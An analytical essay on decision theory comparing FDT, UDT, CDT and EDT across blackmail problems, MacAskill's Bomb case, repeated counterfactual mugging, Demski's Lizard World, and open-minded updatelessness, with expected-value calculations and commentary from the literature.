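An agent that chooses by policy usually refuses to pay blackmailers. In the mechanical blackmail problem of Yudkowsky and Soares, a blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and the agent. She has written a program that sends the agent a letter when it starts, then publishes the information unless the agent wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. Publication would cost each of them $1,000,000. Once the program is running, she can't stop it. She doesn't want to incriminate herself, so she runs it only if she predicts that the agent will pay, and her predictions are perfect.

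A CDT or EDT agent that receives the letter pays, because losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer knows this, so she runs the program. An FDT agent would refuse even after receiving the letter, so she never runs it. A policy of refusing therefore costs nothing, compared with $1,000 for a policy of giving in. CDT and EDT agents would pay beforehand to bind themselves to refuse.

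Soares and Fallenstein's counterfactual blackmail problem has the same structure with larger sums. A researcher obtains the source code of a stock-trading program, which lets him predict it perfectly. He has built a virus that would crash the market and cost him and the program at least $150 million each. Once deployed, the virus lies dormant for a day, and only a payment of $100 million will stop it. The researcher is very risk-averse, so he deploys the virus only when he is quite sure the program will pay.

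Real blackmailers make mistakes. Let M be the demand and D the damage, and suppose that an agent that gives in receives a threat with probability b and an agent that refuses receives one with probability e. Giving in then costs bM on average and refusing costs eD, so refusing is the better policy when

e/b < M/D.

In mechanical blackmail, refusing is the better policy only if refusers receive threats less than a thousandth as often as people who give in. In the researcher's case, if the damage is exactly $150 million, refusers need only receive threats less than two thirds as often, because he demands so much that giving in saves little.

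Yudkowsky and Soares assume that an agent that gives in always receives the threat, so giving in costs it $1,000. They calculate that if the blackmailer wrongly threatens a refuser 0.09% of the time, refusing costs $900 on average, so an FDT agent refuses. The break-even error rate is therefore 0.1%. They add that the agent would pay if the error rate were 0.011%, but refusing would then cost only $110 on average, and the agent should still refuse. The printed figure is probably a slip for 0.11%, at which refusing would cost $1,100.

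### How a mugging differs from a threat

An agent can consistently give Omega $100 for nothing and refuse to pay a blackmailer $1,000 to save a million, because both choices come from the same comparison of policies. Whether Omega asks for money depends on a coin toss, so he asks refusers as often as payers. Refusing saves $100 on tails but gives up the reward on heads. The blackmailer threatens people because they will give in, so an agent that refuses usually avoids the threat.

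Parfit's driver also deals only with people who will pay, but a policy-level agent pays him because his passengers gain from the deal. Being the sort of person who pays gets a stranded traveller rescued, but it attracts blackmailers. One way to tell the cases apart is to imagine that the other party had never existed. The traveller would have died in the desert and Nesov's payer would have been $4,950 poorer on average, whereas the blackmailer's victim would have been $1,000 richer.

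To tell which kind of demand it faces, an agent may need to know why it was approached, because the wording can be the same either way. In Leong's game with the sealed envelope, Omega asks for $1 on one face of the coin, and on the other he punishes agents that he predicts would have refused. If he plays this game with everybody, the agent should pay. If he plays only with agents that he expects to pay, refusers never have to play, and a policy of paying only loses a dollar.

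### Once the letter has arrived

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes a victim who can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible at predicting who will pay, so even someone who would refuse might be threatened. The victim will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing can't deter future blackmailers. FDT still recommends refusing, because people who refuse are less likely to be threatened. Schwarz calls refusing insane, since the victim has already been threatened: "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He admits that this isn't much of an objection, because neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

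In discussing blackmail, Bentham's Bulldog distinguishes a good disposition from a rational act and holds that giving in is rational once the threat has been made. *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* relies on the same distinction.

By the same argument, an agent should refuse Omega after tails, but the argument is more persuasive here because so much is at stake. Nesov's payer gives up $100, whereas an agent that refuses a mistaken threat gives up $999,000. At an error rate of 0.09%, a policy of refusing carries that risk for an average advantage of $100. For a real person, though, losing $1,000,000 may be far more than a thousand times as bad as losing $1,000. The break-even error rate is then lower, and even an agent that chooses by policy may do best to give in.

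Schwarz also disputes the claim that FDT agents do better. Among people who have received a threat, those who follow CDT do far better. FDT agents do better only if we also count the threats they never receive. In a reply to a commenter, Schwarz preferred to compare the theories across a wide range of decision problems, no matter how those problems came about. But in such a comparison, refusers are threatened as often as people who give in. This leaves out the main benefit of refusing, which is receiving fewer threats, so a defender of FDT has no reason to accept the comparison.

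He also suggests making an agent resist blackmail by changing what it wants. A proud CDT agent might prefer being ruined along with the blackmailer to paying, and blackmailers who knew this would leave it alone. This could work, but in mechanical blackmail the agent would have to value its pride at more than $999,000. An agent that proud would also refuse a blackmailer who threatens everyone, even though it would do better to pay. A policy-level agent can treat the two blackmailers differently if it can tell which one it faces.

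### Blackmailers who threaten everyone

In 2022, a commenter told Schwarz that FDT does recommend paying if the demand is small enough and the blackmailer sometimes makes threats unconditionally. The inequality above gives exactly how small the demand must be. If 1% of blackmailers threaten everybody and the rest threaten only people who will give in, an FDT agent will pay any demand below 1% of the damage. If exposure would cost it $100,000, it pays a demand for $1 but refuses one for $99,000. Schwarz replied that some blackmailers could still be reliable enough for FDT to recommend refusing even a $1 demand. He is right, but with damage of $100,000, refusers would have to receive fewer than one threat for every 100,000 received by the same number of people who give in.

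Because an FDT agent sometimes pays, a blackmailer has a reason to threaten everyone and to make sure her victims know she does. In mechanical blackmail, the two sides' policies lead to these results.

| Blackmailer's policy | Agent gives in | Agent refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Threaten only those who will give in | Agent −$1,000, blackmailer +$1,000 | $0 for both |
| Threaten everyone | Agent −$1,000, blackmailer +$1,000 | −$1,000,000 for both |

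The agent does best to give in if the blackmailer will threaten everyone whatever the agent does, but the blackmailer does best not to threaten an agent that will refuse whatever she does. Each side would therefore like the other to treat its policy as settled.

Committing first doesn't always give an advantage. Soares and Fallenstein show this with a variant called retro blackmail. The researcher copies the trading program's original code. Before he decides whether to deploy the virus, the program can rewrite itself so that it will refuse to pay. A CDT program doesn't do this, because the researcher is studying the old code, which nothing it does now can affect. If it is sure that the threat is coming, it would even pay $49 million to avoid the change, since rewriting itself would only turn a loss of $100 million into a loss of $150 million. An updateless version of CDT, which chooses a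 whole policy, still gives in. The program also has to treat the researcher's prediction as depending on its own decision, as UDT and FDT do. It will then rewrite itself, and a researcher who understands the original code will expect this and leave the program alone.

*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) describes this ability as costless commitment, which works better against opponents with more predictive power. It gives no protection against a blackmailer who threatens everyone without trying to predict anything.

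An FDT agent can plan to refuse any blackmailer who adopted a policy of threatening everyone *because* she expected the agent to give in. If she predicts the refusal, she gains nothing by adopting that policy. But she may have adopted it without considering the agent, or she may expect the agent to back down once it sees that she won't. If each side is trying to predict the other, choosing by policy doesn't determine which should give way.

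Threatening everyone can be expensive, though. The blackmailer in mechanical blackmail loses $1,000,000 each time she threatens a refuser, so she profits only if more than 99.9% of her victims give in. The researcher with the virus profits only if more than 60% do. A few refusers can therefore make it unprofitable to threaten everyone, which also protects people who would have given in. This doesn't work if the blackmailer loses nothing by carrying out her threats.

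### Who loses, and to whom

The table compares each policy with its most obvious alternative, which is refusing in the first three rows and giving in to blackmail in the last.

| Policy | Sure loss | Expected loss by the prior | Known loss | Profiting opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay anyone who claims to be Omega (101 impostors per game) | Yes | $5,150 | $100 per demand | Impostors |
| Pay only a verified Omega | No | No | $100 on tails | No |
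| Give in to a blackmailer who never errs | Yes | $1,000 | No | Blackmailer |
| Refuse a blackmailer who errs 0.09% of the time | No | No | $999,000 after a mistaken threat | No |

Giving in to a blackmailer who is a perfect predictor fails every test except known loss, and paying a verified Omega fails only that one. Someone who judges exploitation by known loss alone will therefore say that Omega exploits the payer, even though the payer profits from him on average. They will also have to say that the blackmailer doesn't exploit her victim, though she chose him because he would give in.

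If a blackmailer would have threatened the agent whatever its policy, she still profits when it gives in, but the agent would have lost more by refusing. By the fourth test, her profit therefore does not count against the policy of giving in. She has robbed the agent, but it could not have avoided this by choosing differently.

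## The bomb in the box: when the known loss is death

An agent that refuses a mistaken blackmail threat can lose a lot of money, but it survives. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), William MacAskill described a case called Bomb, in which an FDT agent knowingly burns to death to save $100.

The agent faces two open boxes, Left and Right, and has to take one. Left contains a live bomb, and anyone who takes it will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago simulated the agent to find out which box it would take. She would put a bomb in Left if the simulation took Right, and leave Left empty otherwise. She makes a mistake only once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note saying that she predicted Right and put the bomb in Left. The agent has a happy life. It is the last person in the universe and will never again face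 a choice that someone has predicted, so it can't gain anything later from a reputation or a good habit.

CDT and EDT agents pay the $100 and live. An FDT agent takes Left.

### What taking Left is worth by the prior

The FDT agent reasons that the simulation computed the same function the agent is computing now. If that function returns "Left" when the agent sees the bomb, the simulation took Left too, and the predictor almost certainly put no bomb in the Left box.

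| What the agent does if it sees a bomb | Predictor is right | Predictor is wrong (1 in 10²⁴) |
|---|---|---|
| Takes Left | No bomb, pays nothing | Bomb, burns to death |
| Takes Right | Bomb, pays $100 | No bomb, pays nothing |

On average, taking Left costs 10⁻²⁴ times the dollar value the agent puts on its life, and taking Right costs almost exactly $100. Left is therefore the better policy unless the agent values its life at more than $10²⁶, roughly a trillion times what the whole world produces in a year. If all the people who have ever lived, about 100 billion, met the predictor and had the policy of taking Left, they would save $10 trillion between them, and the chance that any of them would burn is one in ten trillion.

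One commenter on MacAskill's post thought that Bomb relies on our poor instincts about tiny risks. The commenter said most people wouldn't press a button that paid $100 and had the same minute chance of burning them to death, yet people drive across town to save less than that, at far greater risk. The commenter suggested replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine. Left is then the better policy as long as the predictor errs less than one time in eleven, and an agent that sees the fine and takes Left anyway ends up $900 poorer than it had to be. That choice looks stubborn rather than insane, but it is still a known loss, so someone who objects to taking Left because the agent can see what will happen should object to this version too.

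### Certain payoffs

MacAskill thinks the FDT agent violates a basic constraint on rational choice, which he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this constraint, an agent that is certain what situation it is in and what each act would bring should take the act with the highest utility. Some people object that nobody should be completely certain of anything about the world. MacAskill answers that an agent is certain of whatever counts as its evidence, and that he could state a similar principle for near-certainty.

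By this principle, an agent that knows the coin landed tails should also refuse Omega. The principle also forbids paying Parfit's driver after reaching town and leaving the $1,000 in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. Several commenters on MacAskill's post gave such examples, and one complained that the principle does little more than judge FDT by CDT. (EDT agents satisfy it too.)

A commenter called Vaniver described a bet on a fair coin. A good predictor stakes two dollars to your one, but it pays your winnings only if it predicts that you would have paid after losing. Agents that pay when they lose make 50 cents per bet on average. An agent that follows Guaranteed Payoffs keeps its dollar when it loses, so the predictor never pays when that agent wins.

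Anyone who would pay the driver therefore needs some other reason to reject Left. For people who are undecided about Omega, though, Bomb counts in favour of MacAskill's principle, because the principle gives the answer that seems right to nearly everyone. How much it counts depends on whether people are reacting to the certainty of the loss or to its size. The version with the fine suggests that they are reacting largely to its size.

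### What the simulation sees

MacAskill doesn't say whether the simulated agent also sees a bomb, and a commenter pointed out that the answer changes what a policy-level agent should do. Suppose the simulation sees an empty Left box. It will take Left, as anyone would, so a real bomb can only result from a prediction error. What the agent does when it sees a bomb then has no effect on the prediction. Taking Right when there is a bomb costs the agent $100 in one case in 10²⁴, while taking Left kills it equally often. A UDT agent therefore takes Right, in agreement with MacAskill.

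The note causes a further problem, because an agent could plan to do the opposite of whatever the note predicts. If the predictor always left an honest note, she would always be wrong about such an agent. One reader worked through a model with notes and concluded that an almost perfect predictor could hardly ever leave an honest note. In that model, the best policy is to take Left if there is no note and Right if a note reports a bomb.

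Bomb works as MacAskill intended if the predictor predicts only what the agent would do on seeing a bomb, and puts a bomb in Left if it predicts "take Right". The agent can see what is in the box, so it doesn't need a note. Schmied uses a version with transparent boxes, where Right contains a glitter bomb that takes hours to clean up. This version has the further advantage of giving the agent something to lose, since the last person in the universe has little use for $100.

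### An unlucky gambler

Defenders of FDT usually reply that the situation almost never arises. Heighn, a LessWrong user, wrote in *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021) that an agent whose decision theory makes it take Left will virtually never meet the bomb. Vaniver compared MacAskill's objection to calling people fools for boarding a plane that later crashed. Demski, commenting on MacAskill's draft, compared the objection to a gambler taking a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in his favour, losing, and complaining that the bet was irrational.

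These comparisons support having the policy, but they don't show why the agent should go through with it. Unlike the passengers, who boarded before anything had gone wrong, the agent in Bomb knows before it chooses that following the policy will kill it. The gambler has already lost his stake, but the agent can still save its life by paying $100. If the gambler could walk away without paying, we would have to ask whether he should pay, as in Nesov's problem. Bentham's Bulldog therefore thinks the rarity of the case is irrelevant, because the agent is certain that it is facing it.

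Demski also argues that a decision problem should specify how agents come to face it. Bomb includes a predictor and her error rate, so the branches without a bomb are part of the problem, and he thinks it fair to judge a policy by all the branches. If a passing lunatic had put the bomb in Left, an FDT agent would take Right. CDT and EDT agents treat the two problems alike, since they see the same bomb and fee in both. Demski's argument explains why FDT agents treat them differently, but a critic can still say that how the bomb got there shouldn't matter.

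MacAskill doubts that the prior is a sensible standard. Suppose you used to think you preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus, then tasted both and found you prefer hummus. He says that, judged by your prior, you should still choose avocado. But Demski points out that a policy can depend on what you learn. Judged by the prior, "eat whichever you turn out to like" is a better policy than "eat avocado", so a policy-level agent chooses hummus too. The bomb case is different because whether the bomb is there depends on what the agent would do on seeing it, while nothing about the sandwich depends on what you would have done had you liked avocado.

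A better defence of FDT is that its followers accept a terrible outcome only when it is rare enough. They take Left only if the average cost of burning is below the $100 charged for Right. For an agent that values its life at $10 million, the predictor's error rate must be under one in 100,000. Taking Right is also the better policy if the agent's prior gives more than one chance in 100,000 that the predictor is a fraud who puts a bomb in Left whatever she predicts. One commenter remarked that an agent that sees the bomb is more likely to have been misinformed about the predictor than to have encountered her one mistake. So in anything like real life, an FDT agent would pay the $100. It burns only because MacAskill stipulates that the predictor is reliable, just as the payer in counterfactual mugging pays only because Nesov stipulates that Omega is honest.

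Schwarz offers critics a way to accept that the policy is good and still call the act irrational. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* (2022), he says that people who bind themselves to take one box no longer decide anything when the time comes, but execute the plan like automata. Someone who had bound herself to take Left could therefore burn to death without deciding irrationally at the box. But the agent in Bomb hasn't bound itself and is still deciding, so Schwarz's point gives it no reason to take Left.

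### Perhaps the agent is the simulation

Heighn gave a different defence in *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025). MacAskill had written that the FDT agent takes Left knowing full well that it will burn. Heighn denies that the agent knows this, because a simulation of the agent sees the same things and can't tell that it is a simulation. If the simulation takes Left, nobody burns and the real agent saves $100.

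Heighn illustrates this with a story about two identical rooms. Omega tosses a fair coin, puts you to sleep in one room on heads or the other on tails, and gives you a pill that makes you forget what happened just before. When you wake up, you can take a box that contains $10,000 if the coin landed heads or a $100 fine if it landed tails. Taking the box is worth $4,950 on average, so you should take it. It would be pointless to ask whether you should take it if the coin landed tails, because you can't tell how it landed. Heighn thinks MacAskill makes this mistake about Bomb, and that people also make it about counterfactual mugging.

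But CDT and EDT agents would take the box as well, since they don't know which room they are in, and the dispute is about agents that do know. One of Heighn's readers asked what would happen if the predictor analysed the agent's brain instead of running a simulation. FDT would still recommend Left, although the agent would have no particular reason to think it might be a simulation. So Heighn's defence can't be the general reason for taking Left.

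Bentham's Bulldog gives two more answers. We can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious, so an agent that is conscious knows it is real. And if the agent is selfish, then as a simulation it would have no reason to care what happens to the real one. Schwarz gave a similar answer to someone who defended refusing blackmail on the grounds that one might be a simulation, saying he was sure he was the real version of himself.

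Even an unselfish agent would need to be almost certain that it was the simulation. Suppose it cares about the real agent as much as itself and gives a probability c to being real. If it is the simulation, taking Left saves the real agent $100. If it is real, taking Left saves the $100 fee but costs it its life. Compared with taking Right, taking Left is then worth

$100 − c × V,

so with a life worth $10 million, c must be below one in 100,000. An even chance of being the simulation is enough to justify paying Omega, but it isn't nearly enough here.

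An agent that treats its own choice as evidence could still become nearly certain that it is the simulation. Simulated agents that take Left always see the bomb, while real ones see it once in 10²⁴ cases, so an agent that expects to take Left should conclude that it is almost certainly simulated. Heighn goes further and says that the agent is both simulated and real, at different times, and has to choose for both. A causal decision theorist would reject this step, because a real agent's choice can't change what the simulation did.

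The commenter who asked what the simulation sees made the most important concession to MacAskill, that a version of his argument works for human beings. A selfish person who sees the bomb can reason that if she is a simulation, she will stop existing whatever she does, and that if she is real, Left will kill her, so she should take Right. UDT can't give her this advice because it can't represent values that refer to "me". The commenter thought this was a problem for UDT as a theory for humans, but not for AI systems, which nobody needs to build with selfish values.

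Another reader objected that even a selfish person would want to bind herself to Left before opening her eyes. The commenter agreed but didn't see how to answer someone who said she hadn't done so, unless such selfish values are mistaken. An agent who refuses to pay Omega after the coin lands tails relies on the same sort of values.

### A leg for thirty years of life

Agents that take Left hardly ever have to burn, so Bentham's Bulldog added a case in which agents who follow the policy FDT recommends nearly always suffer the loss. Everyone falls into a deep sleep. A predictor who is right 99.9% of the time simulates you. He wakes you if he predicts that, thirty years after waking, you would painfully cut off your leg for no benefit, and otherwise leaves you asleep. Being awake is very good for you. According to FDT, you should cut off your leg after the thirty years. Bentham's Bulldog finds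 this crazy, because you are already awake.

Let W be the value of being awake and G the cost of losing the leg. The policies are worth

cut it off: 0.999 × (W − G)

keep it: 0.001 × W,

so cutting off the leg is the better policy unless losing it is almost as bad as never waking up. This is Parfit's hitchhiker with a leg as the fare. Both agents pay for a benefit that they already have and can't lose. It seems much worse to cut off the leg, partly because it is a heavier price and partly because nobody receives it. The driver at least gets his $100, and the traveller may feel that he owes it to him. But an agent that cares only about its own welfare can't use that difference to justify paying the driver and keeping its leg.

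In a case Schwarz called Procreation, the known loss is a miserable life. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He also has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather exist in misery than not exist. FDT therefore recommends having children. Schwarz concludes that FDT agents have much worse lives here than CDT agents.

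One of Schwarz's readers called the comparison unfair because the CDT agent has better options. He can choose a happy life without children, whereas the FDT agent must choose between misery and probably never having lived. The CDT son does so well because his father followed FDT. A father who followed CDT and faced the same choice would have had no children. A commenter on *A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's On Functional Decision Theory* accepted that an agent that wins would have the children. Schwarz's case is still awkward for FDT, because the son is supposed to let a choice his father made long ago settle whether he ruins his own life.

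### Fifteen lives

Both the bomb and the leg have a feature that makes the agent's loss easier to accept, and paying Omega has neither.

| Policy | How often the agent takes the loss | What it has gained by then | Known loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take Left | Once in 10²⁴ cases | Nothing | Its life, less $100 |
| Cut off the leg | 99.9% of the time | Thirty years awake | A leg |
| Pay Omega | Half the time | Nothing | $100 |

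Someone who takes Left can say that this situation was always unlikely, and someone who cuts off the leg can point to thirty good years. Nesov's payer has neither defense. Paying Omega seems less mad than either of these choices mainly because $100 is a small sum.

In a version discussed by commenters under *Counterfactual Mugging*, Omega asks for fifteen murders instead of money, and on heads it would have explained how to build a friendly artificial general intelligence, which might save far more than fifteen people. One reader said he would commit the murders, though he admitted that this required a great deal of trust in Omega. Another had Omega ask for the destruction of the observable universe in return for a counterfactual reward ten times its size.

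Some readers weren't satisfied with the reply that anyone facing such a demand has probably gone insane. One imagined a world where Omega is well known and trusted, felt much less uncomfortable about the murders there, and concluded that part of the discomfort had been about what other people would think. Another called the reply a dodge and asked what the person should do if she is sane. The possibility of insanity is a good practical reason to refuse, like the suspicion that the predictor in Bomb is a fraud, but neither settles what an agent without such doubts should do.

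At the stated figures, the two main views each treat paying Omega and taking Left alike: both are wrong by MacAskill's principle and right by the expected value of policies. Taking Left also gets the same results as paying Omega on the four tests. It fails only the test of known loss. It involves no sure loss and no expected loss by the prior, and nobody profits from it, since the predictor is dead and no one else exists. So if taking Left is irrational, an agent can be irrational without being exploited by anyone.

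Many people will still want to pay Omega and take Right. An agent could do both consistently if it valued its life at more than $10²⁶, but it would then have to give up $10¹⁷ to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance of dying on the way to the shops. It could instead follow its best policy only when the known loss is below some limit, such as $1,000. It would then pay Omega and the driver, and take Right for $100. But the predictor in the leg case would almost certainly leave it asleep. It would also give in to the blackmailer who demands $1,000, because refusing once the threat has arrived means a known loss of $999,000. A higher limit would avoid some of these results, but neither MacAskill's principle nor the policy view gives a reason to choose one limit over another.

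## The same coin every week

An agent that pays Omega only because $100 is a small sum has a problem if Omega keeps coming back. Abram Demski describes such a case in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024). The coin lands tails and the agent pays. A week later Omega returns, asks for another $100 and explains that he is still using the first toss. He will do this every week forever. If the coin had landed heads, he would also have come every week, and would have given the agent $10,000 each time he worked out that it would have paid that week on tails.

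A UDT agent pays every time. By the prior, each weekly payment adds $4,950 to the value of its policy, as in a single mugging, and paying in one week doesn't change the value of paying in another. Demski assumes that the agent can afford the payments, values every dollar equally and discounts later weeks enough to keep the total finite. In the second week the agent knows that the coin landed tails, but it also knew that in the first week, so if paying once is right by the prior, paying every week is too.

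Demski expects many readers who would gladly pay at first to feel like fools by the hundredth week. He suggests that anyone who still feels comfortable should imagine that Omega uses a digit of pi instead of a coin.

### A hundred weeks

Repetition usually makes paying easier to accept. If Omega tossed a fresh coin each week, an agent that always paid would collect $10,000 in about half the weeks. After 100 weeks with h heads, and ignoring the discount, it would have

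$10,000h − $100(100 − h) = $10,100h − $10,000.

A single head leaves the agent $100 ahead, so it finishes behind only if all 100 coins land tails. With one coin for all 100 weeks, the average and the best and worst possible totals are the same, but those two extremes are far more likely.

| Always paying for 100 weeks | Fresh coin each week | One coin throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Average by the prior | +$495,000 | +$495,000 |
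| Best result | +$1,000,000 | +$1,000,000 |
| Worst result | −$10,000 | −$10,000 |
| Standard deviation | $50,500 | $505,000 |
| Chance of finishing behind | About 1 in 10³⁰ | 1 in 2 |

Fresh coins can also give an updateful agent a reason to pay after tails. If Omega judges the agent by its past behaviour, paying $100 now may help it win $10,000 next week. If Omega instead uses the same coin every week and that coin has landed tails, paying cannot lead to a reward in any later week.

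This policy is not a money pump, because a money pump leaves its victim poorer however chance events turn out. It can look like one to someone who sees only the tails branch, where the agent pays $100 every week, gets nothing, and is certain to be $10,000 down after 100 weeks. On heads, the agent would have made $1,000,000 over the same period, so it has no sure loss. It has no expected loss by the prior either, since it gains $495,000 on average at Omega's expense. As in a single mugging, the policy fails only the test of known loss, but the known loss now grows without limit.

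Using one coin makes fraud harder to detect. If Omega claimed to toss a new coin each week, the chance of ten demands in a row would be 1 in 1,024 if he were honest, so the agent would have reason to suspect him. With one coin, an honest Omega who got tails asks for money every week, exactly as an impostor would, so the agent learns nothing more about his honesty from later demands than from the first. Demski's agent has no doubts about Omega's honesty, but an agent with doubts should resolve them before it starts paying.

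### Paying by instalments

Some readers replied that this is a single mugging paid in installments, since Omega could have come once and asked for $100 a week. Over fifty years, the agent would make 2,600 payments totaling $260,000, and would have received $26 million if the coin had landed heads. One reader who made a similar calculation was happy to pay, although he would doubt the honesty of somebody who didn't mention the later payments at the start.

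The reply seems right. An agent that would pay $10,000 at once for an even chance of $1,000,000 has no reason to refuse to pay the same sum in instalments. If paying in week 100 is foolish because the coin landed tails, paying in week one was foolish too. Repetition matters if the agent is running out of money, since each $100 is then worth more to it than the last, but a single large demand would have the same effect. Demski later conceded that the example persuades mainly people who already share his intuition, and thought his next one was stronger.

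### Lizard World

People who say that UDT agents pay Omega usually assume that the agent's prior matches the story. Demski points out that a real agent has to learn what problem it faces. It has existed for a while and gathered enough evidence to be confident that Omega is describing the game accurately. Under UDT, it should then pay only if nothing else in its prior gives it a stronger reason to refuse.

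Demski's example of a stronger reason is Lizard World. Suppose the agent's prior gives a one-half probability that it lives among lizards instead of on Earth. The lizards value updateful behaviour for its own sake, and they reward an agent whose policy is to act as an updateful theory recommends. (They make an exception for their own offer, which is itself a kind of counterfactual mugging.) If the reward is large enough, a UDT agent refuses to pay Omega on Earth.

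The probability can be far smaller than one half. Let ε be the prior probability of Lizard World and R the reward there, and suppose that on Earth the agent is sure to play Omega's game once. Refusing is the better policy when

εR > (1 − ε) × $4,950.

If ε is one in a million, R must exceed about $4.95 billion. At $5 billion, refusing has an expected value of $5,000 under the prior, slightly more than paying. The lizards could offer less if the agent thought it was unlikely to meet Omega. If it put the chance of playing his game at only one in a thousand, $5 million would be enough.

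The lizards resemble No-mega, the predictor that rewards agents for refusing Omega, but Demski uses them to raise a question about evidence. An agent on Earth sees no lizards. If what it sees favours Earth by a billion to one, an updating agent lowers the probability of Lizard World from one in a million to about one in 10¹⁵, which makes the expected value of the $5 billion five millionths of a dollar. A UDT agent sees the same things and may be just as sure that it is on Earth, but it still chooses its policy by the prior, so it will keep refusing Omega however much evidence it collects.

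Nobody exploits this agent. It keeps its $100 on tails, and its policy is the best one according to its prior. If there are no lizards, it has only passed up a good gamble. But lizards could equally well reward agents that burn $100 whenever they find themselves on Earth. A UDT agent that gives this a one-in-a-million chance would burn the money if the reward were above $100 million, which is a known loss that benefits nobody on Earth.

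### Why not leave the lizards out?

The agent's builders could give Lizard World a probability of zero, but then no evidence could ever raise it. An agent that has to learn about an unfamiliar world therefore needs a broad prior. The usual theoretical example is Solomonoff's prior, which covers every world that a computer program could generate and favours those with shorter programs. Many of these worlds are very strange, and in some of them rewards depend on what the agent would do on Earth.

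An updating agent soon learns to disregard most of these worlds, but a UDT agent must keep counting any world whose rewards depend on its actions, as it does with No-mega's world. Demski objects that such an agent probably won't learn in the sense that matters, because imaginary lizards will be directing its actions.

One reader objected that updating agents have a similar problem. An agent that gives a high prior probability to a god who never intervenes on Earth but rewards people after death for not eating apples would never eat apples. Demski agreed, but thought the problem was worse for UDT, because a UDT agent has to deal with lizards it knows don't exist in its world as well as gods that might.

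Another reader suggested the imagined worlds may cancel out, as No-mega and MetaOmega do if they are equally likely. Demski admitted he had overstated his case, but he doubted everything would cancel, and a small imbalance would restore the problem. Suppose an opposite world, which rewards paying Omega, offers the same amount as Lizard World and is only 1% less likely. The lizards then have a hundredth of their former influence, so they need to offer $495 billion instead of $4.95 billion, but the prior can include worlds where they offer that much.

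A limit on how much any outcome can be worth would help more. If no reward could count for more than $1 billion, a world with a one-in-a-million chance of being real could change the expected value of paying or refusing by at most $1,000, and the agent would pay Omega. However, five such worlds that all reward refusing could together add $5,000 to the value of refusing, which is more than Omega's offer is worth.

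### Updating late

As one remedy, Demski considers letting the agent update on everything, but slowly. P₀ is the agent's original prior, and Pₙ is that prior updated on the first n observations. Under *Eventual Learning*, the agent at time t follows UDT with the prior P_f(t), where f(t) grows without limit but can lag behind t. If f(t) were always zero, this would be ordinary UDT. If f(t) equals t, the agent is fully updateful. When f(t) is between zero and t, the agent has updated on its older observations but not yet on its recent ones.

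Suppose the lag is one year. Once the agent has been on Earth long enough, the lizards stop influencing it. It still pays when Omega tosses a fresh coin, because it hasn't yet updated on this week's result. With the old coin, it pays for 52 weeks and then stops. That loses $5,200 if the coin landed tails and gains $520,000 if it landed heads. Under the original prior, its policy is worth $257,400 over 100 weeks, $237,600 less than always paying.

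Such an agent also disagrees with its later self. In week one it can foresee that it will stop paying after a year, which is a mistake by the prior it is still using, so it would rewrite itself to keep paying if it could. An imaginary critic in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* makes this objection to any departure from UDT. Demski answered that he knew of no proof that UDT agents would leave themselves unchanged either, and that a UDT agent with a broad prior would probably rewrite itself because of its ignorance.

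That answer has since weakened. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study when agents keep their properties over time, which they call *tiling*, and sketch basic results for several versions of UDT. But stability alone doesn't answer the worry about lizards, since an agent could be content to keep burning $100 for their sake.

Demski also describes a stricter condition, *Learning-UDT*. For the agent's original prior P₀ and each updated version Pₙ, there must be a time after which all the agent's decisions are best by that prior. This is impossible with Omega's old coin, because paying every week is best by P₀, while refusing is best by any prior updated on the result. The condition can hold only if the agent's prior leaves out games in which one old fact affects payoffs in another branch for ever.

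He compares this to a common assumption in learning theory, that the world contains no deadly traps. Theorists make this assumption so they can study learning, since an agent that might die from any experiment can't safely explore. The critic in his dialogue replies that leaving such games out of the prior doesn't remove them from reality, and that the agent would be deluded. Demski concedes for the sake of argument that an Omega who returns forever is possible. He also leaves open whether any rich prior meets the condition and still leads the agent to pay in ordinary muggings.

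### Keeping an open mind

A different remedy changes the prior itself. It addresses the worry in *Embedded Agency* that an earlier self can't plan for possibilities it never thought of. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) proposes that when an agent thinks of a new possibility, it should revise its prior to give that possibility the probability it should have had from the start. The agent then follows the policy that is best by the revised prior, among those consistent with what it has already done. This differs from ordinary updating because the agent doesn't condition on what it has seen since the start.

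They illustrate this with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Alice's opponent moves first and can predict her perfectly. She gets 0 if only he swerves, −1 if only she does, and −10 if they crash. If her policy is to drive on even when he does, he foresees this and swerves, so she plans never to swerve. Then she sees him drive on, and it occurs to her for the first time that some drivers are crazy and never swerve.

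Let p be the probability that Alice should have assigned to crazy drivers at the start. Never swerving has an average payoff of −10p, while swerving whenever the other driver goes on has a payoff of −1. An open-minded Alice therefore swerves if p is above 10%. But a sane opponent can foresee this too, so he deliberately drives on to make her think of crazy drivers and swerve.

Alice could avoid this by being closed-minded and sticking to her original plan. She would never give way to a sane opponent, but she would crash into every crazy one. If p is 20%, she would average −2, compared with −1 for an open-minded Alice. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always follow the best policy by its revised prior and also be immune to this kind of manipulation, and they prefer the best policy. The sane driver profits from Alice's open mind, but his profit doesn't count against her policy by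 the fourth test of exploitation, because she can't tell the two kinds of driver apart and would do worse on average by never swerving.

This kind of open-mindedness doesn't stop an agent from paying on the old coin. The agent knew from the beginning that the coin could land either way, so it learns of no new possibility at the hundredth demand. Open-mindedness also doesn't solve the Lizard World problem, because an agent that first hears of Lizard World while on Earth might add it to its prior and start refusing Omega.

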